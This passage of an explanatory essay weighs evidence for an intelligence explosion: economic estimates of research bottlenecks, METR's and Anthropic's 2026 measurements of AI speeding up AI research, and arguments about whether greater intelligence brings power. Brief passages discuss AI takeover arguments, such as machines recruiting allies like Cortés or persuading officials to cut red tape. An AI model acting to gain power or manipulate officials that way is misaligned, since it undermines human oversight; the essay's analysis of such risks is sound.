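Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ is 2.58, which would allow a software-driven explosion. For their second, they assume that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models, which keep growing, so each useful experiment takes more computing power over time. This estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

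Neither estimate is reliable. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the first one fell to 0.89, below the threshold, though they describe the results of all their checks as similar. They also didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute cost a third as much as its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

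A different ratio of research compute to training compute wouldn't change the results if it had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Assuming a constant ratio weakens the second estimate most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of full-size experiments a company can run never changes, so the calculation can't show how companies trade off experiments against staff. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

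Chan and colleagues point out that the data don't show whether researchers need bigger experiments as models grow. Researchers can already use very small experiments to predict some features of large models, as scaling laws show, and automated researchers might get better at making such predictions. But small experiments may be of little use for testing ideas that only work at a large scale.

A shortage of compute could also matter in training. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute, so some new algorithms may be of little use without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further has no effect. They also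 suggest a more hopeful explanation for the transformer result, that researchers found algorithms suited to growing compute because compute was growing. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have a reason to look for algorithms that improve capability without more compute.

Adding researchers may speed up progress less than the models assume. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that progress also depends on how well people or machines can divide up research and combine the results. If a discovery takes ten experiments, each designed using the result of the one before, a million researchers would still have to run them one at a time.

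### Software, chips and factories

A lack of chips would hold back an intelligence explosion in software, but AI might also improve the chips or make more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three cases by how much of the work AI takes over.

| Explosion | What AI improves | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
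| Software | Algorithms, data and other software | About 3 months, to train a new model | about 50% |
| AI-technology | Software and the technology of chips | Many months, to update factories and produce the new chips | about 75% |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and the number of chips | Years, to build new factories | about 90% |

The percentages are very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can collect data on how their own staff do it. Chip technology would come next and the factories last, because automating them requires capable robots.

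The kinds of explosion with the longest delays are also the most likely to accelerate. A software explosion has to overcome diminishing returns with a fixed supply of chips. Returns to research have been much better in chip technology, where each doubling of research spending has led to about five doublings of the computation a dollar could buy. If robots can build robots and chip factories, twice as many robots can build twice as many of both. A full-stack explosion doesn't face Whitfill and Wu's bottleneck in the same way, because it produces the compute that the researchers need.

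Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible. They measure progress by effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by software efficiency.

- In the gradual scenario, only a full-stack explosion is strong enough to accelerate. It begins at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024, because of the delays, and eventually reaches doubling times of months or less.
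- In the bumpy scenario, a rapid software explosion fades after raising effective compute about a thousandfold. Improvements in chips and factories start another acceleration later.
- In the rapid scenario, software improvements raise effective compute at least a millionfold within months. The resulting technology shortens the delays in making chips, so the next explosion begins before anyone notices a slowdown.

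### Months or hours?

Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. In the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, Davidson and Tom Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they put little faith in the specific numbers.

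Even the faster of these outcomes would take much longer than the hours that Bostrom and Yudkowsky once thought possible. Davidson and colleagues consider it very unlikely that AI could go from human-level to superintelligent within days, because compute is limited and training a new model takes about three months. They report that in a model of such takeoffs, the transition takes months even under very aggressive assumptions. They also point out that language models had arguably reached human level by 2025, by the standards of the earlier debate, and superintelligence had not followed.

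Progress could still become far faster later. Davidson and colleagues think effective compute might eventually double every day or so, about a hundred times the recent pace. Some software improvements take only a day to make and test. For chip production, their best precedent is the fruit fly, which grows from an egg to an adult in about a week and can lay up to 100 eggs a day. A well-fed population can therefore double its total amount of brain in a few days. Davidson and colleagues admit that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and that machines able to make general-purpose chips might take longer to copy themselves.

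## How much does AI speed up AI research today?

By the best available estimate, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had a year or two earlier, and AI was probably responsible for most of the difference. Much larger figures, such as a 45-fold rise in the code each engineer contributes, are compatible with this estimate because they don't measure overall progress. AI can do a great deal of any one task, such as writing code, running experiments or choosing what to investigate, without making overall progress much faster.

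### Writing code

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, daily code contributions per engineer were over 45 times the 2024 level. Claude's share was 80% in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Both figures count code regardless of its value. Claude's share can also rise without saving anyone any work. If an engineer typed as much code as in 2024 and Claude added 44 times that amount, Claude's share would be about 98%. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

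Suppose, though, that all the code is useful. A project takes an engineer ten weeks, five of them writing code and five doing everything else, such as deciding what to build, waiting for results and checking them. If coding becomes 45 times faster, the first five weeks shrink to about half a working day, but the other five weeks stay as they were. The project now takes 5.11 weeks, which is 1.96 times as fast. In general,

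speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the time that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets.

| Share of the work sped up 45 times | Whole project | Whole project if that share took no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.24 times as fast | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.96 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 31 | 100 |

When coding is half of the work, making it infinitely fast instead of 45 times faster would barely speed up research overall. Having AI speed up 90% of the work instead of 50% would help much more, so how much of the work AI can do matters more than how quickly it does the tasks it has already taken over.

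This explains how coding speed can rise far more than the pace of progress, but not why the amount of code rose 45-fold. An engineer who finishes projects 1.96 times as fast, with the same amount of code in each, produces only 1.96 times as much code. To reach 45 times, each project would have to contain 23 times as much. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, made this point about an earlier, eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. He argued that if the other work were a strict bottleneck, it would limit the amount of code as well as the pace of progress. (Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.) So either AI has sped up much of the other work too, or engineers now write a lot of code that wouldn't have been worth writing before. One reader of Kwa's post described the second possibility, saying that engineers can try many more product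 ideas because trying one takes little effort, but they find good ones about as often as they used to.

### Running experiments

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, developed by Epoch AI, as running from level 0, where AI does nothing, to level 5, where it works without people. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. To rate the work, Anthropic used its own models and drew on Slack messages and other work records.

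Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI judge AI's work. Written records such as Slack messages may also miss what people contribute in conversation. These problems cast doubt on the 26% figure, but less on the upward trend, because a constant bias wouldn't turn 1% into 26% in six months. But the index measures who does the work, not how long it takes, so it can't show how much faster the research goes.

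AI looks much less independent in OpenAI's figures, which Ramez Naam, a science-fiction and technology writer, discusses in a September 2026 essay for the blog Noahpinion. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. If a two-hour job consisted of eight such tasks, and one failure ruined it, the models would finish only about 30% of these jobs alone. This calculation is pessimistic, because real models can notice and fix some of their mistakes. Still, OpenAI's models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes, while METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could reach the same rate on METR's coding tasks of up to three hours. Naam admits that the two sets of tasks aren't the same, but the gap is large enough to be a reason to be careful about using benchmarks to predict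 how AI will do in a laboratory.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), however, isolates one part of the job by testing how well models design experiments and interpret the results. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent (always Claude Opus 4.8) writes and runs the code and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. The eight tasks include choosing text to train a language model on and making a model resist hostile prompts.

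Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, and paid them to read up on the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and budget. The best attempt on each task became the standard. If the best expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach some score and a model needed 10, the model counted as twice as efficient.

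Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human's, including salary. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, and about every 14 months before that.

The models' final scores, however, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, a score rises by about 15% in three months. The two trends are consistent if, near the experts' level, raising a score by another 15% takes about twice as much computing. A model that is 15% better then reaches the old score in half the time. Part of the recent acceleration may therefore come from models reaching the stage of each task where further gains take much more computing, so that a modest improvement saves a lot of computing.

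There are also reasons to think the models would do worse in a real laboratory. The tasks are easy to score, and each runs on one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop could have been chance. The models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much the results varied by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

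### Choosing what to research

TasteVal gave models the problems to work on. A laboratory also has to decide which problems are worth a month of its computing time, and there is little evidence that AI can do this.

Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher during real research sessions. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. But the test used sessions in which the researcher was about to take a wrong turn, so the model would presumably beat researchers less often in ordinary sessions. Anthropic also cautioned that Claude hadn't yet shown the judgement to choose which problems matter most.

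In another test, called TASTE, a model chooses the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs Anthropic collected, while Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree on 77%. Guessing would score 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is barely high enough to rule out luck.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 of the AI submissions with published research to look for original ideas. Most of the better ones combined known methods in a new way, and some altered a known method. None contained a component that was missing from the literature, but neither did the experts' submissions. Forty hours of computing on a set problem may be unlikely to produce inventions, whether the work is done by AI or by experts.

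### The overall pace

METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

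The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but calls that number very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI's help alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast.

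Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and, to avoid helping competitors, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Also, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI improves fastest on those.

The main objection is that AI assistance may have had little to do with the recent speed-up. The best score on Epoch AI's index had already begun to grow almost twice as fast after April 2024. Epoch AI connects that change with the rise of reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to think at length before they answer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, that this was really a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Since each company sped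 up once, by a similar factor, Anthropic may just have been late in getting the full benefit of the same training method.

METR partly agrees. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew afterwards. A better training method should raise the pace once, while AI assistance that keeps improving should keep raising it. A year of scores from one company is too little data to distinguish these two explanations.

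The size of the speed-up also depends on the line fitted to the scores. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that they fit quite well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. The scores of unreleased models make it hard to hold that there was a jump and no acceleration, though thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could support that view. Because these models are unreleased, people outside the company see the acceleration late.

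### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff give a much higher number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

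Even a real twelvefold gain wouldn't make the company progress 12 times as fast, because faster researchers would still share the same chips. When staff were reporting a fourfold gain, Anthropic said it would take a gain roughly ten times larger to double overall progress. But Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that progress would probably double if everyone's work really went five times faster.

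Suppose that every doubling of researchers' speed multiplies progress by the same factor. A twelvefold gain in their speed would then make progress 2.9 times as fast on Redwood's guess and 1.6 times as fast on Anthropic's. METR's estimate of 2 lies between them. The staff could therefore be roughly right about their own work even if the company is moving only twice as fast. How much a company gains from faster researchers depends on whether researchers can replace experiments, a dispute that Whitfill and Wu tried to settle with data on companies' spending.

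### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A doubled pace shows that AI is helping, but not that the help will build on itself. Naam calculates that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects extremely rapid progress, but doubts it will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough. He says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In his introduction to the essay, the blog's host called himself agnostic because the case rests on many assumptions.

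The gap appears much smaller in Cunningham and colleagues' work. They estimated that research productivity rises 9% per index point, compared with the 15% needed, so the loop would have to be about 1.7 times stronger. They and Naam may define the loop's strength slightly differently, but an estimate like this can easily change by a factor of three or more.

The input that matters most is how productive AI really makes researchers. If the true gain was smaller than the fourfold one behind the 9%, the estimate shrinks with it:

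| True gain in productivity | Rise per index point | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9% | 1.7 times |
| 2 times | 4.5% | 3.4 times |
| 1.5 times | 2.6% | 5.9 times |

If the staff were really only one and a half times as productive, Cunningham and colleagues' model gives a result within Naam's range.

Accounting for AI's experimental skill makes a self-sustaining loop more likely. Cunningham and colleagues left it out, but Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that it makes experimental computing about 15% more productive per index point. With this included, the loop would sustain itself over most of the range of assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, but only if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only under the more favourable half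 of those assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The calculation also assumes that skill on eight small tasks carries over to a large laboratory, and that AI gets better at choosing problems as quickly as it gets better at designing experiments. Tests of AI's judgement so far give little support for the second assumption.

### What researchers expected

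Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

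Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw steady improvement as a clear way forward, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen of the 25 researchers, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished carrying out research from having the ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part would be recognising a good idea, since a machine can produce any number of ideas. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

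Each camp had an unflattering explanation for the other's views. One academic said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that AI companies have investors to impress, and people at the companies admitted that believers are more likely to work there. Neither explanation shows who is right. People inside the companies had seen more of the evidence but also had more reason to be excited by it.

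The numbers are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues found some of the 182 people they invited by searching for papers on self-improvement, and others through personal contacts. People who thought the subject was silly had little reason to spend an hour taking part.

Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and METR's findings about unreleased models suggest that this has begun. Another participant proposed watching for the point when AI makes researchers ten times as productive. A year later, Anthropic's staff reported more than a tenfold gain, while the company's models were improving about twice as fast.

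## How far would greater intelligence change the world?

AI has sped up coding at Anthropic far more than the company's overall progress. Much smarter machines might likewise change the world less than their abilities suggest. The last claim in the singularity argument is that greater intelligence has very large effects, and its defenders usually start with analogies to the power of humans over other apes and the conquest of some human societies by others.

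### Humans and apes

A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts. The difference is fairly modest, yet humans went on to control the planet, and chimpanzees now survive only where people leave them enough forest. The argument is that a machine ahead of us by a similar margin could change the world as much as we have.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to this kind of comparison in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think power, the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters, and that intelligence is a poor stand-in for it.

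History supports separating intelligence from power. People had brains of about the present size long before farming, but there were at most a few million of them, living by hunting and gathering. There are now about eight billion people, and some have been to the moon. Because the brain hardly changed, larger numbers, better institutions and accumulated knowledge must explain almost all of that increase in power. A modern person alone in a forest, with no tools or training, has little power over a chimpanzee.

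Chimpanzees had just as long as humans to build up knowledge, but they accumulated very little. Brains explain why only humans could do it, even if most of the later growth in human power came from culture. Human power over other animals also began before farming. Most of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas died out after people arrived, and hunting was probably a major cause, though the climate may have contributed.

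So the analogy is good evidence that a gap in mental ability can eventually have enormous effects, but poor evidence that they come quickly, since human intelligence took hundreds of thousands of years to have them. Machines could skip most of that wait because they start with what people have written down, but to go further they would have to discover things nobody knows yet.

### Small advantages in war

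In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that groups of people have repeatedly used small advantages to dominate others. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who had a relatively small lead in science, technology and planning, and whose brains were not significantly different from those of the people they conquered.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. His men had steel, horses and guns. They also had tens of thousands of local allies who resented Aztec rule, and they brought smallpox, which killed much of the city's population. In 1520, before the epidemic reached the city, the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out and killed hundreds of them.

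The alliances partly support Yudkowsky and Soares, because Cortés needed skill to find and keep his allies, and a clever machine might recruit people too. The smallpox doesn't support them, because nobody planned it. The example is also famous because the Spaniards won, and to learn how often a small advantage decides a conflict, we would have to count the failures as well. In southern Chile the Mapuche resisted Spanish conquest for more than two centuries, and disease kept European armies out of most of tropical Africa until the nineteenth century.

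Since the two sides in the Spanish conquest of Mexico were equally intelligent, the conquest can only show what better technology and organisation achieve. It is relevant to machines if greater intelligence would give them better technology, which depends on how quickly thinking leads to inventions.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in under a decade, once it contributes as much to research as all human researchers combined. They illustrate this pace by imagining the last hundred years happening ten times as fast. The United States would have dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project started, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

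MacAskill and Moorhouse start with how fast AI's research effort is growing. By their 2025 figures, the compute used to train leading models rises 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute about three times as effective. Together these raise "effective" training compute more than tenfold a year. They assume that developers could use all of this gain to run ten times as many copies of an equally good model on the same chips. The supply of chips for running models also grows 2.5-fold a year, so the number of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year. That is an increase of 2,400%, 600 times the roughly 4% annual growth in human research effort.

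The tenfold figure may be too high. According to a footnote in their paper, halving the cost of running a model takes four times the effective training compute, not twice. The number of AI researchers would then grow about eightfold a year. But the price of a given level of performance had been falling about tenfold a year.

Their conservative scenario for the decade after AI matches human researchers assumes no growth in training compute and slower growth in everything else. AI research effort still rises fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive scenario, it rises a hundred-trillion-fold.

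They convert effort into progress with a version of the equation that Jones proposed in 1995:

growth rate of technology = αS^λ A^(−β)

Here S is total research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They take λ = 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast. They take β = 2.4, so each time technology doubles, the same research effort produces less than a fifth of the percentage growth it did before.

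With research effort growing 4% a year, technology settles into growth of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. A century at this rate multiplies the level of technology by about 3.5. To fit the same progress into ten years, technology has to grow ten times as fast. That takes an immediate 21.5-fold increase in research effort, followed by growth of 40% a year to make up for the increasing difficulty of the research:

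21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620

A ten-million-fold increase is far more than this. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that even their conservative scenario would deliver more than 300 years of progress in the decade. (Solving the equation exactly gives slightly less, about 280 years.)

### The assumption that matters most

The conclusion doesn't depend much on how fast AI research effort grows. If that effort rose only 3,000-fold over the decade instead of ten-million-fold, the equation would still give about a century of progress.

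How far greater intelligence would change the world depends largely on whether extra thinking can make up for shortages of the other things research needs. The basic model treats an AI researcher as a full substitute for a human one, although human researchers also have hands, laboratories and time to wait for results. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss two alternatives. In one, thinking accounts for 70% of research effort, and physical inputs, such as equipment and manual work, account for the other 30%. In the other, which they credit to Phil Trammell, each tenfold increase in thinking adds the same amount to the speed of research, because researchers run out of work they can do in parallel. Progress could be limited even more by the kind of bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied in AI research, where unlimited labour might only double output if the supply of experiments stays the same.

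The table applies each assumption to the same ten-million-fold increase in AI research effort. Physical inputs don't grow, and discoveries get harder at the same rate in every row.

| What extra thinking does for research | Years of progress in ten years |
|---|---|
| Replaces every other input | about 280 |
| Counts for 70% of research effort, with the other 30% fixed | about 170 |
| Adds a fixed amount of speed with each tenfold increase | about 38 |
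| Can at most double the research done | about 14 |

The top row describes a complete transformation of the world and the bottom row a good decade, although AI is the same in both. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear" under Trammell's assumption.

They have several reasons to expect something closer to the top of the table. AIs doing research could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most informative experiments, and could learn more from data that people have already collected. Simulations could replace some experiments. High returns would also attract money for more laboratories, which robots would eventually run.

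MacAskill and Moorhouse add that progress is an average over many fields, so mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine. This argument is weaker. If mathematics advanced by a century but there were no new medicines, most people would notice much less change than "a century of progress" suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that when productivity rises quickly in one part of the economy, that part can shrink as a share of the whole. This happened to farming, which now makes up less than 1% of US output.

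AI researchers have tended to expect the effects to be large but delayed. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent put the chance of explosive technological progress at 20% within two years of human-level AI and 80% within thirty. Both medians were the same in the survey's earlier rounds, going back to 2016.

### A proof and a clinical trial

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He adapts the question from the economic concept of marginal returns to labour, meaning how much one more worker would add. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from another pilot.

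A mathematical proof is close to one extreme. Suppose a proof takes ten years of thinking and a week of checking, while a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of experiments and clinical trials. Now suppose thinking becomes 1,000 times faster.

| | Before | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Also needs only one year of experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 10 years | 11 days | – |
| Drug | 10 years | 8 years | 1 year |

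Faster thinking makes the proof over 300 times quicker but barely helps with the drug. This is one reason AI's most impressive results so far have been in mathematics.

In the last column, better thinking shortens the experiments themselves. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and small effects do take more patients to detect. Suppose half of patients survive for five years without a new drug. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement, a trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group if the drug raises survival to 55%, but only about 20 if it raises survival to 90%. Regulators also move faster when a treatment clearly works. For example, they approved the first mRNA vaccines against Covid in about nine months.

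However, even when a drug works very well, researchers must wait five years to measure five-year survival, unless they have an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predicts who will survive. Finding such a sign takes intelligence, but checking that it predicts survival may take another five years of following patients. Amodei thinks the problem is worst for drugs against ageing, because ageing takes decades.

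He lists four other limits besides the speed of the outside world:

- Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. A superintelligence might do little better until somebody built a larger accelerator.
- Chaos. Even an extremely capable AI could forecast a chaotic system, such as the weather, only slightly further ahead than we can. (People can sometimes control what they can't predict, though. An engineer who can't forecast next year's floods can still build a dam.)
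- People and their laws. An AI that respects them can't skip the safety trials or force anyone to change their habits.
- The laws of physics. No amount of intelligence will send a signal faster than light.

Some of these limits weaken over time. An AI could help design the larger accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what we now learn from experiments on live animals. Amodei therefore expects returns to intelligence to be low at first and to rise as AI finds ways around the limits.

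For biology, he predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the rate. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but about 25 years passed before anyone saw how to use it.

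The example shows that a discovery can be available for decades before anyone makes it, but not how many more such discoveries there are. Biologists have recorded many other oddities in bacteria, and we remember this one because it proved useful. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, so he has a reason to be optimistic about its benefits. But his estimate is for millions of copies of machines somewhat smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. Far smarter machines might need even fewer experiments.

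He doubts that AI could deliver a century of biological progress in one year, but he is open to the idea that it could deliver a thousand years' worth in five to ten. These views are consistent because a project that needs five successive rounds of one-year experiments takes five years however clever the staff are, but thousands of such projects could run at the same time.

### Factories that build factories

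Many inventions change little until somebody manufactures them in large numbers. Human labour has always limited how fast industry can grow, because more machines are of little use without people to run them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that capable robots would remove this limit and could start an "industrial explosion", in which factories and robots build more factories and robots.

A high-tech factory takes one to three years to build. If automated factories could each build a copy of themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them worked on doing so, their number would grow roughly 1.75-fold every two years, doubling about every two and a half years.

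The other estimate is based on how quickly a robot would pay for itself. A good humanoid robot costs about $100,000. It could work nearly all day and night, about five times the hours of an employee who earns $50,000 a year, so its work would be worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 for electricity, repairs and other costs, it would pay for itself in under six months, and its owner could then buy another. This calculation assumes wages from when robots are scarce. If robots became common, the price of their work would fall, and each would take longer to pay for itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the market would eventually saturate.

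Natural limits leave room for much more growth. Humanity uses energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times as much energy as humanity uses now. A hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings, or about 17 years if each doubling takes two and a half years and just over three years if each takes six months.

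Growth would probably be slowest at the beginning, when people still have to build the first capable robots. In a discussion under the forum post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, one commenter expected shortages of electricity and chips to hold back growth. The poster replied that if one component ran short, people or machines would redesign the product without it. Brains show that nature can make a human-level computer from little more than sugar, water and oxygen. The commenter agreed that these problems have solutions but pointed out that redesigning a whole industry takes many steps, one after another. Shortages are unlikely to stop growth for good, but designing around them could easily take years.

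### Organisations

Even a product that works and is easy to make needs people to accept it. The economist Luis Garicano told Epoch AI that however many proteins you invent, you don't have a medicine until the regulator approves one, and the medicine does no good until doctors learn to use it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) centre their outlook in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on the view that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the technology will. They still call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They criticise both those who treat today's professions and rules as fixed and those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, a group that includes the heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest opponents. Both camps tend to end the discussion when somebody points out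 that clinical trials would delay AI's cures, whereas Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make the trials faster, for example by testing some drugs in computer simulations.

They also doubt that AI is close to doing research by itself. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

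Narayanan and Kapoor based their earlier case for slow adoption partly on medicine and criminal justice. One tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Mistakes like this make institutions cautious, and many still used decades-old statistical methods.

The strongest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, whose members forecast rapid AI progress. It argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it installs a sepsis detector, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT, and 76% of doctors in one study had used it to help with clinical decisions. Language models spread this way because they are general and work a little like a human assistant, so they fit into existing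 jobs. The project also argues that only a few adopters matter at first: AI companies, governments and armed forces. If AI companies can build a superintelligence with little outside help, slow adoption by hospitals won't prevent it.

This is a good answer to the claim that caution will keep AI out of important work, but a weaker one to the question of how fast the results will arrive. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT may make fewer mistakes, but the next drug still has to go through trials. The project expects a superintelligence to get round such obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. It might, but officials have resisted good arguments from clever people before, and some delays protect patients.

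Competition is a more reliable source of pressure. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if even one country waived its permit rules and let industry grow as fast as possible, it would soon have most of the world's industry. Other countries would then have to follow it or fall behind.

The economist Tyler Cowen expects institutions to resist change for a long time. In the Sana Labs interview *Tyler Cowen*, he predicted that AI would add only about half a percentage point to annual growth, because at least 40% of the US economy consists of sluggish institutions such as government, universities and parts of health care. With growth of 2.5% instead of 2%, the economy would double in 28 years instead of 35. But the sluggish 40% can't explain such a small effect by itself. If the other 60% grew by 10% a year and the sluggish part not at all, the whole economy would still grow by 6% at first.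 Cowen's figure also requires AI to have a modest effect on the organisations that adopt it willingly.

### What adoption data can tell us

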